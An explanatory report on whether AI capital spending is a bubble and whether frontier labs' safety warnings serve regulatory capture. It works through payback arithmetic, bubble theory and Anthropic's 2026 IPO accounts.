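# Is AI investment a bubble, and do safety warnings protect the largest AI companies?

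## The two claims and what links them

Artificial intelligence became a mass-market product in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Such systems need large numbers of specialised chips and data centres to house them. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta (Facebook's parent) are together on course for roughly $700 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*, an autumn 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, gives that figure and a forecast of close to $1 trillion for 2027.

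Over the same years, the people who run leading AI companies have warned that the technology might do terrible harm. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a public statement that compared the risks of AI with those of nuclear war and pandemics, as Business Insider reported. By July 2026, each of the three had published a proposal for regulating the most capable models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

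Many people suspect both that nobody will earn back the money invested in AI and that safety warnings are a way of getting rules that keep competitors out. These are separate claims and need separate evidence.

### What would make each claim false

The financial claim is that AI investment is a bubble, meaning that companies and investors are paying more than the expected future earnings can justify. A bubble can form around a technology that works. The Business Times notes that Britain's railway mania collapsed in 1847 and the railways went on to transform the economy, but most of the early investors missed the gains. The claim is false if customers outside the AI industry end up paying enough, and soon enough, to cover the cost of the chips and buildings plus a reasonable return. Timing matters because an AI chip may earn money for only two to five years, whereas railway track lasted for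 decades. Changes in share prices neither prove nor refute the claim, since investors may be wrong when they push prices up or down.

The claim about warnings is really a bundle of four questions:

- Would the rules that these companies propose help incumbents, the companies already established in the market? The answer is no if the rules burden the largest developers and leave newcomers alone.
- Do the companies really press for such rules? A chief executive can ask for regulation on a stage while the company's lobbyists work against the bill.
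- Do the people who give the warnings believe them?
- Are the warnings true?

People who accuse the largest AI companies of using safety warnings to protect themselves usually assume that safety rules would help those companies, that the companies want the rules, and that the fear is at least partly feigned. Many then conclude that the danger is not real, which does not follow.

During the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, bootleggers made fortunes selling liquor illegally because the ban closed the legal brewers and bars that would have undersold them. Even if a bootlegger had bribed politicians to keep the ban and given speeches on the evils of drink without believing a word, we would still have to examine livers to find out whether alcohol damages them.

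The accusers themselves use Prohibition as an example. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) borrowed economists' idea that reform movements combine "Baptists", who sincerely want a ban, with "bootleggers", who profit from it. In AI, he wrote, the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money behind regulatory barriers. But he also wrote that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right, and that attacking anyone's motives is not enough. His argument against the danger is instead that AI is a machine without goals of its own.

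A speaker's stake in being believed is still a good reason to discount a warning that rests only on the speaker's word. That can make the testimony worthless as evidence of danger, but it can't make it evidence of safety. The speaker's interest matters less when outsiders can check the grounds for the warning, as with a published experiment or an investigated accident. Even when the danger is real, a rule proposed in response could be a bad one that protects the wrong people.

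### Who pays whom

Both claims depend on how money moves through the industry, which has several layers.

| Layer | Examples | Where its money comes from | What it spends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Cloud companies that buy chips | Design, manufacturing, memory |
| Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies | Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle | Older businesses such as advertising and software, renting out computing, bonds | Chips, data centres, power |
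| Neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips | CoreWeave | Labs and hyperscalers that rent capacity, lenders | Chips, interest |
| Frontier labs, which train the most capable models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Subscribers, business users, investors or a parent company | Computing, staff |
| Open-weight developers, whose models anyone can download and run | Moonshot AI, DeepSeek | Investors, paid services built on free models | Computing, staff |
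| Customers | Banks, hospitals, retailers, manufacturers, individuals | Their own work | Access to models |

In the simplest case, a hospital pays a lab to use a model, the lab pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company pays a chipmaker. Some money also runs the other way. The Business Times reports that Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI and guaranteed up to $105 billion in leases on a data centre campus that will house its chips for OpenAI. Nvidia also owns part of CoreWeave and has agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. These deals are examples of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys the supplier's product. Only money from outside the industry can ultimately cover its costs. Circular financing is compatible with strong demand, but it makes it harder to tell from sales figures how much of that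 demand comes from outside.

Companies at different layers of the AI industry do not all want the same rules. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model, so it has reason to welcome many developers, and in July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a defence of open models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a letter making a similar case. OpenAI's signature is evidence against the view that every frontier lab wants open models gone, but it is weak evidence because signing a letter takes little effort. Alphabet's interests are even harder to determine, since it owns a frontier lab, a cloud business and a large advertising business.

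### Why a rule could be worth money

A lab pays to train a model before it can sell any use of it, and afterwards each use costs only electricity and chip time. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on training and each unit of use then costs it $1 to supply. If it sells five billion units a year at $3 each, it recovers the training cost in a year. Now a rival offers an equally good model at $1.20, and the lab has to match the price. The lab keeps selling because it still makes 20 cents a unit, but at the same volume that comes to only $1 billion a year. At that rate it would need ten years to recover the training cost, and newer models will probably replace this one in one or two. These figures are invented, and in practice the lower price would increase use and reduce the loss. But on these figures, a rule that took the rival off the market would be worth up to $9 billion a year to the lab.

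Open-weight models add to the competitive pressure, because any cloud company can run one and sell access without having paid to train it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Axios described as reaching frontier-level performance. AI shares fell after this cheaper competitor was released (Investing News Network, 2026).

The more doubtful it is that a lab can earn back its spending, the more it stands to gain from a rule that restricts its rivals. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece of October 2026, makes this argument explicitly and adds a second gain. Labs spend heavily because other labs do, so a slowdown that bound them all would let each one cut its costs without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake it. The piece cites OpenAI's losses, which grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite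 record revenue, and raises the question of whether open models are the real target. This establishes a motive, but the piece has no document or witness to show that anyone acted on it.

Amodei disputes the premise that the rules would fall on rivals. In a post on X in the summer of 2026, he wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, including open-weight developers. A law written that way would bind the lab in the example and leave the rival free to sell at $1.20. Readers can check his claim against the text of the bills.

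Publicity also links the two claims, though more loosely. Andreessen suggested that some people who build AI dwell on its dangers to claim credit for important work. On that view, warning about AI also advertises it, and talk of world-changing power could help support the valuations that sceptics call a bubble.

Either claim can still be true without the other. Investors may lose their money on companies whose founders are sincerely frightened of AI, and a very profitable company may still want fewer rivals. It is hard to believe both that AI will disappoint investors because it does too little and that it is about to become uncontrollable. There is no such conflict if investors lose out because competition passes the gains to customers, since a technology can be powerful, dangerous and unprofitable for the people who built it.

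### The accusation from 2023 to 2026

The charge against the warnings emerged within months of ChatGPT's release. In May 2023 Altman told a congressional hearing that government intervention was critical to managing the risks of AI. He also assured lawmakers that he did not want to slow down small startups or open-source projects, though they would still need "to comply with things" (Fortune, 2023). The Economist published *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) later that month, and Andreessen's essay followed in June.

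In October the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had co-founded the research team Google Brain and taught Altman at Stanford, made the accusation plainly. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He feared a licensing requirement for AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). Hinton's departure is evidence that companies did not simply invent the fear, but it doesn't show how they might use a fear that others sincerely hold.

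In a post of 29 October 2023, reproduced by DailyAI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve an industry, or part of it, over the public. In December Meta and IBM launched an alliance for open AI development, and an IBM executive repeated the capture charge. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) noted that technology leaders on all sides were lobbying for rules that would favour them. It also recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had admitted that there were commercial incentives against open source as well as a longer-term worry about safety.

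The accusers also had interests at stake. Meta and IBM were promoting open models, and Andreessen's firm invests in startups. Those interests are a reason to check their claims, but they don't refute them, just as a lab's interest doesn't refute its warnings.

By 2025 the charge had reached the White House. On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about building powerful systems that their makers do not fully understand. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025)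 judged from long experience of corporate talk that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", though this is one editor's impression and concerns only their sincerity.

The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. Sacks replied "go ahead", in remarks that the conservative site Townhall reprinted at length in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI led the field and needed nobody's permission to slow down. If they demanded regulation as a condition of slowing down, he would consider it another attempt at regulatory capture. Ng had called the fear of extinction a bad idea, whereas Sacks conceded that the unreleased models might be frightening but saw bad faith in the request for rules. His argument is weaker where a lab that slows down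 alone would lose ground to one that does not, the situation that Amodei's call for coordination addresses.

At the end of November, Amodei outlined legislation that included mandatory risk assessments and outside audits. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks again called it regulatory capture, arguing that these are fixed costs that large labs can absorb and makers of small custom models cannot. Whether this version of the charge is right depends on which companies would have to pay, not on anyone's motives.

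### Talk of a bubble

For three years after ChatGPT's release, according to The Business Times, investors treated all AI spending as an investment in future returns, though doubts arose periodically. Shares fell in early 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost model. In July of that year, a widely cited study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that 95 per cent of organisations saw no measurable positive return on AI after six months. In September, Nvidia pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of several deals that started people worrying about circular financing.

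By December 2025, investors were openly debating whether to cut their holdings before a bubble burst, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street sees AI bubble coming*. Optimists replied that the largest spenders were rich, profitable companies whose shares were far cheaper relative to expected profits than technology shares had been at the height of the dot-com boom.

Markets fell and recovered several times in 2026, and the argument shifted. In December, Investing News Network treated the demand for AI as real and attributed the year's nervousness mainly to the rising cost of the loans, buildings and electricity needed to meet it. The Business Times also accepts that the demand exists, but doubts that customers outside the industry will pay enough, soon enough, to justify the capital already committed.

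## Theory: what a bubble is and what AI investors need to earn

To judge whether customers will pay enough, soon enough, we need to know how much is enough. Economists start from the money an asset will pay its owner, and the same arithmetic works for a share in Nvidia and a building full of Nvidia's chips.

### Price, fundamental value and bubble

The fundamental value of an asset is today's worth of all the payments that its owners can expect from it. Later payments count for less, because money in hand could earn a return in the meantime and because the payments may never come. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today. Any price then splits into two parts:

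price = fundamental value + bubble component

The bubble component is the part of the price that the expected payments cannot justify. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, derives from this definition how a bubble has to behave. For example, a share that will pay $5 a year forever has a fundamental value of $50 if investors require a 10% return. If it trades at $70, the bubble component is $20. A buyer at $70 requires a return of $7 a year but gets only $5 in dividends, so the price has to rise to $72 within the year. The dividends have not changed, so the fundamental value is still $50 and the bubble component has grown to $22.

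A bubble component must therefore grow at the rate of return investors require. After ten years, the share in the example would cost about $102 and still pay $5. If investors also see a 20% chance each year that the bubble will burst, it must grow by 37.5% in each year it survives to make up for the risk. *Bubble Economics* (2023) gives an equivalent test, which discounts the asset's resale price in some future year to today and moves that year further and further away. Without a bubble, this discounted price shrinks to nothing, but in the example it never falls below $20.

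This definition does not mention a crash, although in everyday speech a bubble is a surge in prices followed by a crash. *Why Bubbles Occur* reports a count by Greenwood and colleagues, who found 40 booms in American industries between 1928 and 2012 in which share prices more than doubled within two years. In 21 of them, prices fell by at least 40% over the next two years. In the other 19, prices kept rising, by an average of 21% in the first year. A crash therefore followed a surge only about half the time, and even then it may have come from bad news that nobody could have foreseen.

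Overpricing matters beyond the stock market because it rewards wasteful building. If investors value each dollar spent on data centres at $1.50, a company can please its shareholders by building more, even when each dollar will earn back only 80 cents. There can also be too much investment in AI without a bubble in AI shares, because managers can overbuild with cash from an older business. The company's shares can still be fairly priced, since a fair price already allows for the waste.

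### Why anyone would pay too much

A rational investor may pay $70 for a share worth $50 if they expect to sell it for more. But this doesn't work if everyone has the same information and knows when trading will end. Nobody will pay more than $50 on the last day, so nobody will on the day before, and so on back to the present. A bubble among rational investors with the same information needs new buyers who keep arriving forever, an economy that grows at least as fast as the bubble, and some limit on the supply of the overpriced asset. AI fits the last condition badly, because companies can issue more shares and build more data centres.

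Giglio and colleagues looked for bubbles of this endless kind in British and Singaporean housing. Some homes there are sold on leases that end after hundreds of years, so under the theory only homes that buyers own outright could have a bubble. The two types of home sold for the same price, even during the housing boom of the mid-2000s. This is evidence against the theory as an explanation of ordinary booms, though theorists have not abandoned it. *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (2025) presents a model with two growth regimes. A technology with uses across the economy necessarily lifts share prices above fundamental value in one regime, and prices return to fundamentals in the other. An investor cannot use the model to tell which regime the economy is in.

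Behavioural accounts drop the assumption that everyone reasons well. Some investors expect recent gains to continue, so they buy, and their buying produces the gains they expected. Others trust their own information too much. Better-informed investors could bet against them by short selling, or selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. But short sellers lose money while the price keeps rising, and some experts prefer to join the boom and try to sell before it ends. *Why Bubbles Occur* argues that disagreement matters more than irrationality. Two sensible investors may each think a share is worth $50 and still pay $60, if each believes the other could become more optimistic next year.

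Credit can push prices up even when nobody is optimistic. Suppose an asset has equal odds of being worth $150 or $50, for an average of $100. An investor with $10 who can borrow the rest without interest could pay $140 and still break even on average. In the good case the investor repays $130 and keeps $20, and in the bad case the investor loses the $10 and the lender bears the rest of the loss. A careful lender would charge for that risk or refuse the loan, so credit raises prices this way only when lenders are careless or poorly informed. Debt also makes the fall worse, because borrowers who cannot repay must sell to people who value the asset less. But a crash can happen without much borrowing, as in 2000, when few investors had borrowed to buy technology shares before the dot-com crash.

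### When prices rise and fall without a bubble

Share prices can also rise and fall as they do in a bubble while investors value everything correctly. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built the best-known model of how this can happen. In their model, a new technology appears, and nobody knows how much it will raise productivity. A few companies try it on a small scale, and everyone learns from their results. The rest of the economy adopts it only if the expected gain is large enough to cover the cost and risk of switching.

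Good results from a new technology raise the expected profits of the companies pioneering it, which lifts their share prices. Good results also make it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology. While the technology is small, its failure would hurt only a few companies, and investors can spread that risk by holding other shares. Once everyone uses it, a disappointment would hurt all shares at once, so investors require a higher return, which lowers share prices. Suppose investors expect a pioneer to earn $10 a year forever and require an 8% return, which makes it worth $125. If further success raises the expected profit to $12 a year but the required return to 12%, the company's value falls to $100.

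In this model, investors never expect the fall. The fall looks inevitable afterwards because historians study the technologies that succeeded, and in those cases the risk did spread. Pástor and Veronesi found some of the predicted signs in the data. During the 1850s, American railway shares became far more sensitive to movements in the rest of the market, and the sensitivity of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index doubled between 1997 and 2002.

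Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its original computer code and found that prices fall before adoption only if the economy must decide on a date fixed in advance. Near that date, a little good news can change the decision from never adopting to adopting immediately, and the required return jumps. If companies can adopt whenever they like, the risk builds up gradually and prices rise until adoption, at least under the settings they consider realistic. The dot-com record also fits the model poorly. The model requires good news about profits while prices fall, but the pioneers' profits fell along with their share prices. AI companies' prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to December 2025, which gives no sign of the mechanism either, though that period ends before the market falls of 2026.

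The model is also of limited use for judging whether companies are building too many data centres, because it treats investment in the new technology as negligible. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge that it cannot explain overbuilding such as the optical fibre that companies laid in the 1990s and never used.

### Why a high price proves little by itself

Fundamental value depends on payments that have not happened yet, so nobody can observe it. Suppose a share will pay $4 next year and investors require a 10% annual return. If they expect payments to grow by 5% a year forever, the share is worth $80, which is $4 divided by the gap between 10% and 5%. At 6% growth it is worth $100, and at 7% it is worth $133. An analyst who assumes 5% growth will see a $20 bubble in a price of $100, but there is no bubble if growth is actually 6% or if investors require only a 9% return.

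Economists call this the joint-test problem. Any test for mispricing also tests the valuation model it uses, so a failed test doesn't show whether the price or the model is wrong. Eugene Fama, who formulated the problem, told Walker in the interview *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, "You need a model that tells you how prices get formed." In *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, Cochrane and Moskowitz rank this point at least as high as Fama's famous definition of an efficient market.

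New technologies make the problem worse because there is little history from which to estimate growth. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that fundamental value can itself grow explosively while a technology spreads, causing standard statistical tests to report bubbles that are not there. But the lack of history also lets an optimist defend almost any price by assuming enough growth.

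Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, accept that no single test can show whether AI is a bubble. They recommend judging each layer of the industry separately and combining valuations with evidence on prices, publicity and repayment. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas, such as privately held model developers and speculative data centre projects. They base this judgement on other people's evidence, since the paper sets out a method but does not apply it to new data.

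### What $100 billion of capacity has to earn

A payback calculation does not use share prices. It still needs assumptions about the future, but these can be checked against company accounts and contracts within a few years.

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips and data centres that last five years and are then worthless. Its lenders and shareholders require 10% a year, which is the company's cost of capital. The company must collect the same amount A every year, so that five payments discounted at 10% add up to $100 billion:

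A × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³ + 1/1.1⁴ + 1/1.1⁵) = $100 billion

The bracket comes to 3.79, so A is about $26.4 billion. If the equipment lasts only three years, the bracket has three terms and comes to 2.49, so A rises to about $40.2 billion. The company must have this much left each year after paying for electricity, repairs and staff. If these running costs take 40% of revenue, the company needs revenue of about $44 billion a year over five years or $67 billion a year over three.

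In Wang and Chen's accounting version of the condition, each year's revenue must cover that year's share of the purchase price, the running costs, and a return on the capital still tied up. Excluding running costs, the required revenue in the five-year example falls from $30 billion in the first year to $22 billion in the last, because less capital remains tied up. Both methods give the same total present value.

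The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Needed each year before running costs | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, 10% cost of capital, running costs 40% of revenue | $26.4bn | $44.0bn |
| Life of three years | $40.2bn | $67.0bn |
| Life of seven years | $20.5bn | $34.2bn |
| Cost of capital 5% | $23.1bn | $38.5bn |
| Cost of capital 15% | $29.8bn | $49.7bn |
| Running costs 20% of revenue | $26.4bn | $33.0bn |
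| Running costs 60% of revenue | $26.4bn | $65.9bn |

The revenue needed depends most on how long the assets last. Shortening asset life by a tenth raises it by about 9%, while raising running costs by a tenth adds about 7% and raising the cost of capital by a tenth adds less than 3%. The cost of capital would have to reach about 29% to raise the revenue needed as much as cutting asset life from five years to three. The cost of capital matters more for longer-lived assets such as railway track. Doubling it from 5% to 10% raises the yearly charge by 75% for an asset that lasts 40 years, compared with 14% for chips that last five.

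The example overstates the income needed by ignoring that buildings and power equipment outlast chips. If a third of the money goes on things that last 20 years, the annual income needed after running costs falls to about $21.5 billion with five-year chips and $30.7 billion with three-year chips. But the example also assumes steady income from the start, which is optimistic because chips usually earn less as better ones arrive. If income after running costs falls by 20% a year, a five-year project has to bring in about $37.7 billion in its first year instead of $26.4 billion.

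Economists at the Bank of Italy reached a much more optimistic result from market prices. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimated that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building. At October 2025 list prices, it rented for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, and it cost about $190,000 a year to run. A fully rented rack would pay for itself in about a year. By the method above, the owner needs about $1.4 million a year over five years to earn 10%, so the rent could fall by almost 80% and still provide that return.

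Those are prices for customers who rent by the hour. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that large customers get discounts on long contracts, that some chips stand idle or break, and that the estimate leaves out the cost of management software. They do not expect these details to change the overall result radically, but discounts could matter a lot if most capacity goes to a few large customers.

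The bigger gap is that the calculation covers only the company that rents out the chips. Its customer is often a lab, which has to recover the rent from its own customers and also pay researchers and sales staff. A lab may also use many of its chips to train new models, which brings in no money at the time, so the chips that serve customers have to earn enough to cover all of them. If the lab pays its rent with investors' money, the rental company recovers its costs even though the industry as a whole has yet to earn anything back. The running costs of a rack are 2–3% of its rent, whereas the 40% in the example is an assumption about the whole chain.

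### Why strong demand may not be enough

Suppose two companies sell equally good models and both have spare chips. Either can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, and it gains from doing so as long as the price exceeds the extra cost of serving them. Economists call this Bertrand competition. It pushes the price down until it covers only the cost of each extra use. For the lab in the earlier example, that price is $1, and the lab would never recover its training costs.

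Data centres face the same difficulty on a larger scale. The owner in the five-year example needs $44 billion a year, of which about $17.6 billion is running costs. The other $26.4 billion covers equipment it has already bought. Switching the chips off would not recover that money, so the owner is better off running them as long as revenue exceeds $17.6 billion. Prices can therefore fall by 60% before the owner has a reason to shut them down. If prices fall by half, every chip may still be in use, but the owner has only $4.4 billion a year left after running costs towards the $26.4 billion it needs. Full data centres are therefore good evidence of demand, but they do not show that the owner will recover its investment.

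Competition is strongest where customers can switch easily. A software company can often switch its requests from one model to another with modest changes, and some companies use several models at once. Wang and Chen list low switching costs and cheap open-weight substitutes among the risks to model developers and application makers, but they measure neither, so the strength of this pressure is still unclear.

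Cloud companies, like labs, may keep spending because their rivals do. A cloud company that stops buying chips may lose customers who also pay for its older services. Wang and Chen call such spending partly defensive. It can make sense for each company and still lower returns for all of them.

### Why prices might hold

The case for lasting profits starts from the same high cost of training. The lab in the earlier example sells five billion units at an average cost of $3 each. A lab that sells 20 billion units of an equally expensive model has an average cost of $1.50, so it can undercut the smaller lab and still make money. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded from such economies of scale that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could.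 Scarce data, computing power and skilled staff also keep newcomers out. But Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among less capable models.

Even if Vipra and Korinek's theory is right, today's investors may not be repaid. Several companies may spend heavily to become the one that survives, but only the survivor earns the reward. How much it can charge also depends on how far cheaper models lag behind its own. When Vipra and Korinek wrote, open models were well behind the best commercial ones. The open-weight Kimi K3 suggests that a lead can now be brief.

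Scarcity protects prices while it lasts. A company gains nothing by undercutting a rival if it has no spare chips to serve the rival's customers. Carpinelli and colleagues cite evidence that data centres were running close to capacity in 2025. They warn that building too little is also dangerous, because a company short of chips has to ration its service or raise prices and may lose users. They quote Amodei as saying that when demand has grown by about 1,000% a year for two years, forecasting the next year is almost impossible. But high rents encourage more building, which eases the scarcity, so later data centres may not be justified.

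Some customers will also pay well above the cheapest price for the best model. If an error costs $1,000, and the best model fails once in 100 attempts while a cheap one fails three times, the best model saves $20 per task on average, so it is worth paying an extra $10 per task to use it. The premium disappears on tasks that both models do equally well. A lab that depends on the premium must therefore spend part of it on training better models to stay ahead.

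### Four conditions for repayment

Whether AI investment pays off depends on four things, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

1. Revenue growth. Customers outside the industry have to spend more, and do it while the chips still work. If the five-year project earns nothing in its first year, perhaps because the site is waiting for a power connection, the revenue it needs in each of the other four rises from $44 billion to about $58 billion.
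2. Asset life. What counts is how long a chip earns money, which may be shorter than the time until it breaks or longer than its time at the frontier. Carpinelli and colleagues note that owners can move older chips to less demanding work.
3. Margins. Enough of each dollar has to remain after running costs. At $44 billion of revenue, a price cut of 10% with no extra sales takes away $4.4 billion, or a sixth of the money available for repayment.
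4. Cost of finance. Lenders and shareholders have to accept a return that the project can pay. The interest rate itself has a modest effect on short-lived equipment, but a company that must keep replacing its chips also needs investors who are willing to fund the next purchase.

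## Company accounts: what AI earns and what it costs

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders judged the finances of frontier labs from leaks and from figures the labs chose to release. On 26 October Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. It added third-quarter accounts on 2 November and updated its spending commitments on 10 November. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so most of what outsiders know about its finances still comes from leaked documents.

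### Anthropic's revenue and operating costs

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Its revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone. The operating result in the table is revenue minus the cost of running the business, before interest and changes in the value of financial instruments. Compute means chips, data centres and the power to run them.

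| | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.59bn | $4.73bn | $11.56bn | $16.96bn |
| Operating result | −$8.06bn | −$1.67bn | +$0.97bn | −$0.57bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $7.3bn | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 159% | 72% | 48% | 58% |

Most of the 2026 figures appear in *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. Subtracting the second-quarter figures from the half-year totals gives the first-quarter operating loss and compute bill.

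Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters and by 47% between the second and third. Compute costs grew faster than revenue in the third quarter, and Anthropic spent about 80 cents more on compute for each extra dollar of sales. The company blamed its return to an operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity secured at short notice. ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that this capacity cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and that Anthropic expects to use more of it in the near term.

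Anthropic also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without them, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the quarter. Its preferred measure, adjusted operating income, excludes both those charges and pay in shares. That figure was $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter. Pay in shares uses no cash, but it is still a cost to the other shareholders because it reduces the percentage of the company they own.

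Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. That left it 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier, and 66 cents after marketing and fees to the companies that resell its models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that most of the compute bill, at least $5.93 billion of $8.95 billion, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

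These figures show that Anthropic does not lose money on every request, as AI companies are often suspected of doing. But it runs all its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides their cost between research and customers, so outsiders cannot check the 85 cents. Anthropic also cannot treat research as optional, because a lab that cut its research budget would look very profitable only until a competitor's better model took its customers. In the newsletter thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI speed up AI research, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not.

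### Why the half-year loss was $80.7 billion

Many headlines reported much larger losses of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and $104 billion for the first nine months. About nine-tenths of the half-year loss, $72.4 billion, came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Hindustan Times. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares in the borrower.

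Suppose investors lend a company $1 billion and may swap the loan for 1% of its shares. When the company is worth $100 billion, those shares are worth the same as the loan. If its value rises to $250 billion, they are worth $2.5 billion, and accounting rules require the company to record a loss of $1.5 billion. No money has left the company. Its other shareholders bear the cost, because they own a smaller share of the more valuable company once the investors make the swap.

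Anthropic recorded such charges of $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, as its valuation climbed. A fall in the valuation would have produced a gain. The charges therefore reflect what investors thought Anthropic was worth, and are almost no evidence of whether its customers pay enough.

The cash figures are more useful here. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion from investors in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable on that basis, though he wrote before it reported its third-quarter operating loss. Anthropic held $131.8 billion at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal.

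A lab that rents most of its computing can have healthy cash flow while its largest bills are still to come. Other companies carry the chips and buildings on their balance sheets, and the lab pays for them over the years it uses them.

### Where Anthropic's revenue comes from

About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, and the rest came from subscriptions. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, and together they accounted for 74% of revenue. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that qualifying customers as a group spent about nine times as much in the latest quarter as in the same quarter of 2025. This figure excludes consumers on fixed-price plans.

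Anthropic still depends considerably on a few customers, but less than it did. In 2025 two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of revenue, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer exceeded 10%, and the five largest together made up about 25% (21% in the third quarter). Anthropic also estimates that 5–7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms, so enforcing them would reduce its revenue.

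Anthropic's sales channels are also concentrated. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 by selling its models to their own cloud customers (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*). They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. This doesn't make the revenue circular, because the end customer may well be a bank or a hospital. But the three companies also supply Anthropic's computing and make or sell rival models, and Amazon and Google each own a large stake in Anthropic.

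The accounts don't show how much of the money comes from outside the AI industry. Anthropic's revenue includes both software startups spending their investors' money on Claude and retailers paying out of their profits, without distinguishing between them. Anthropic has almost 12,000 large customers, so startups are unlikely to account for most of the total, but nobody outside the company can measure their share while the largest customers remain unnamed.

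### The $895.4 billion of commitments

On 2 November Anthropic put its total purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* had reported an earlier figure of $518 billion, from a confidential draft of the prospectus, which covered deals with six partners over about a decade. All three totals cover more than one year of spending.

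The payments in the 2 November filing fall into three periods:

- $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months to the end of September 2027.
- About $378 billion more is due by the end of 2030, an average of $116 billion a year.
- Almost all of the remaining $448 billion falls between 2031 and 2045, an average of about $30 billion a year.

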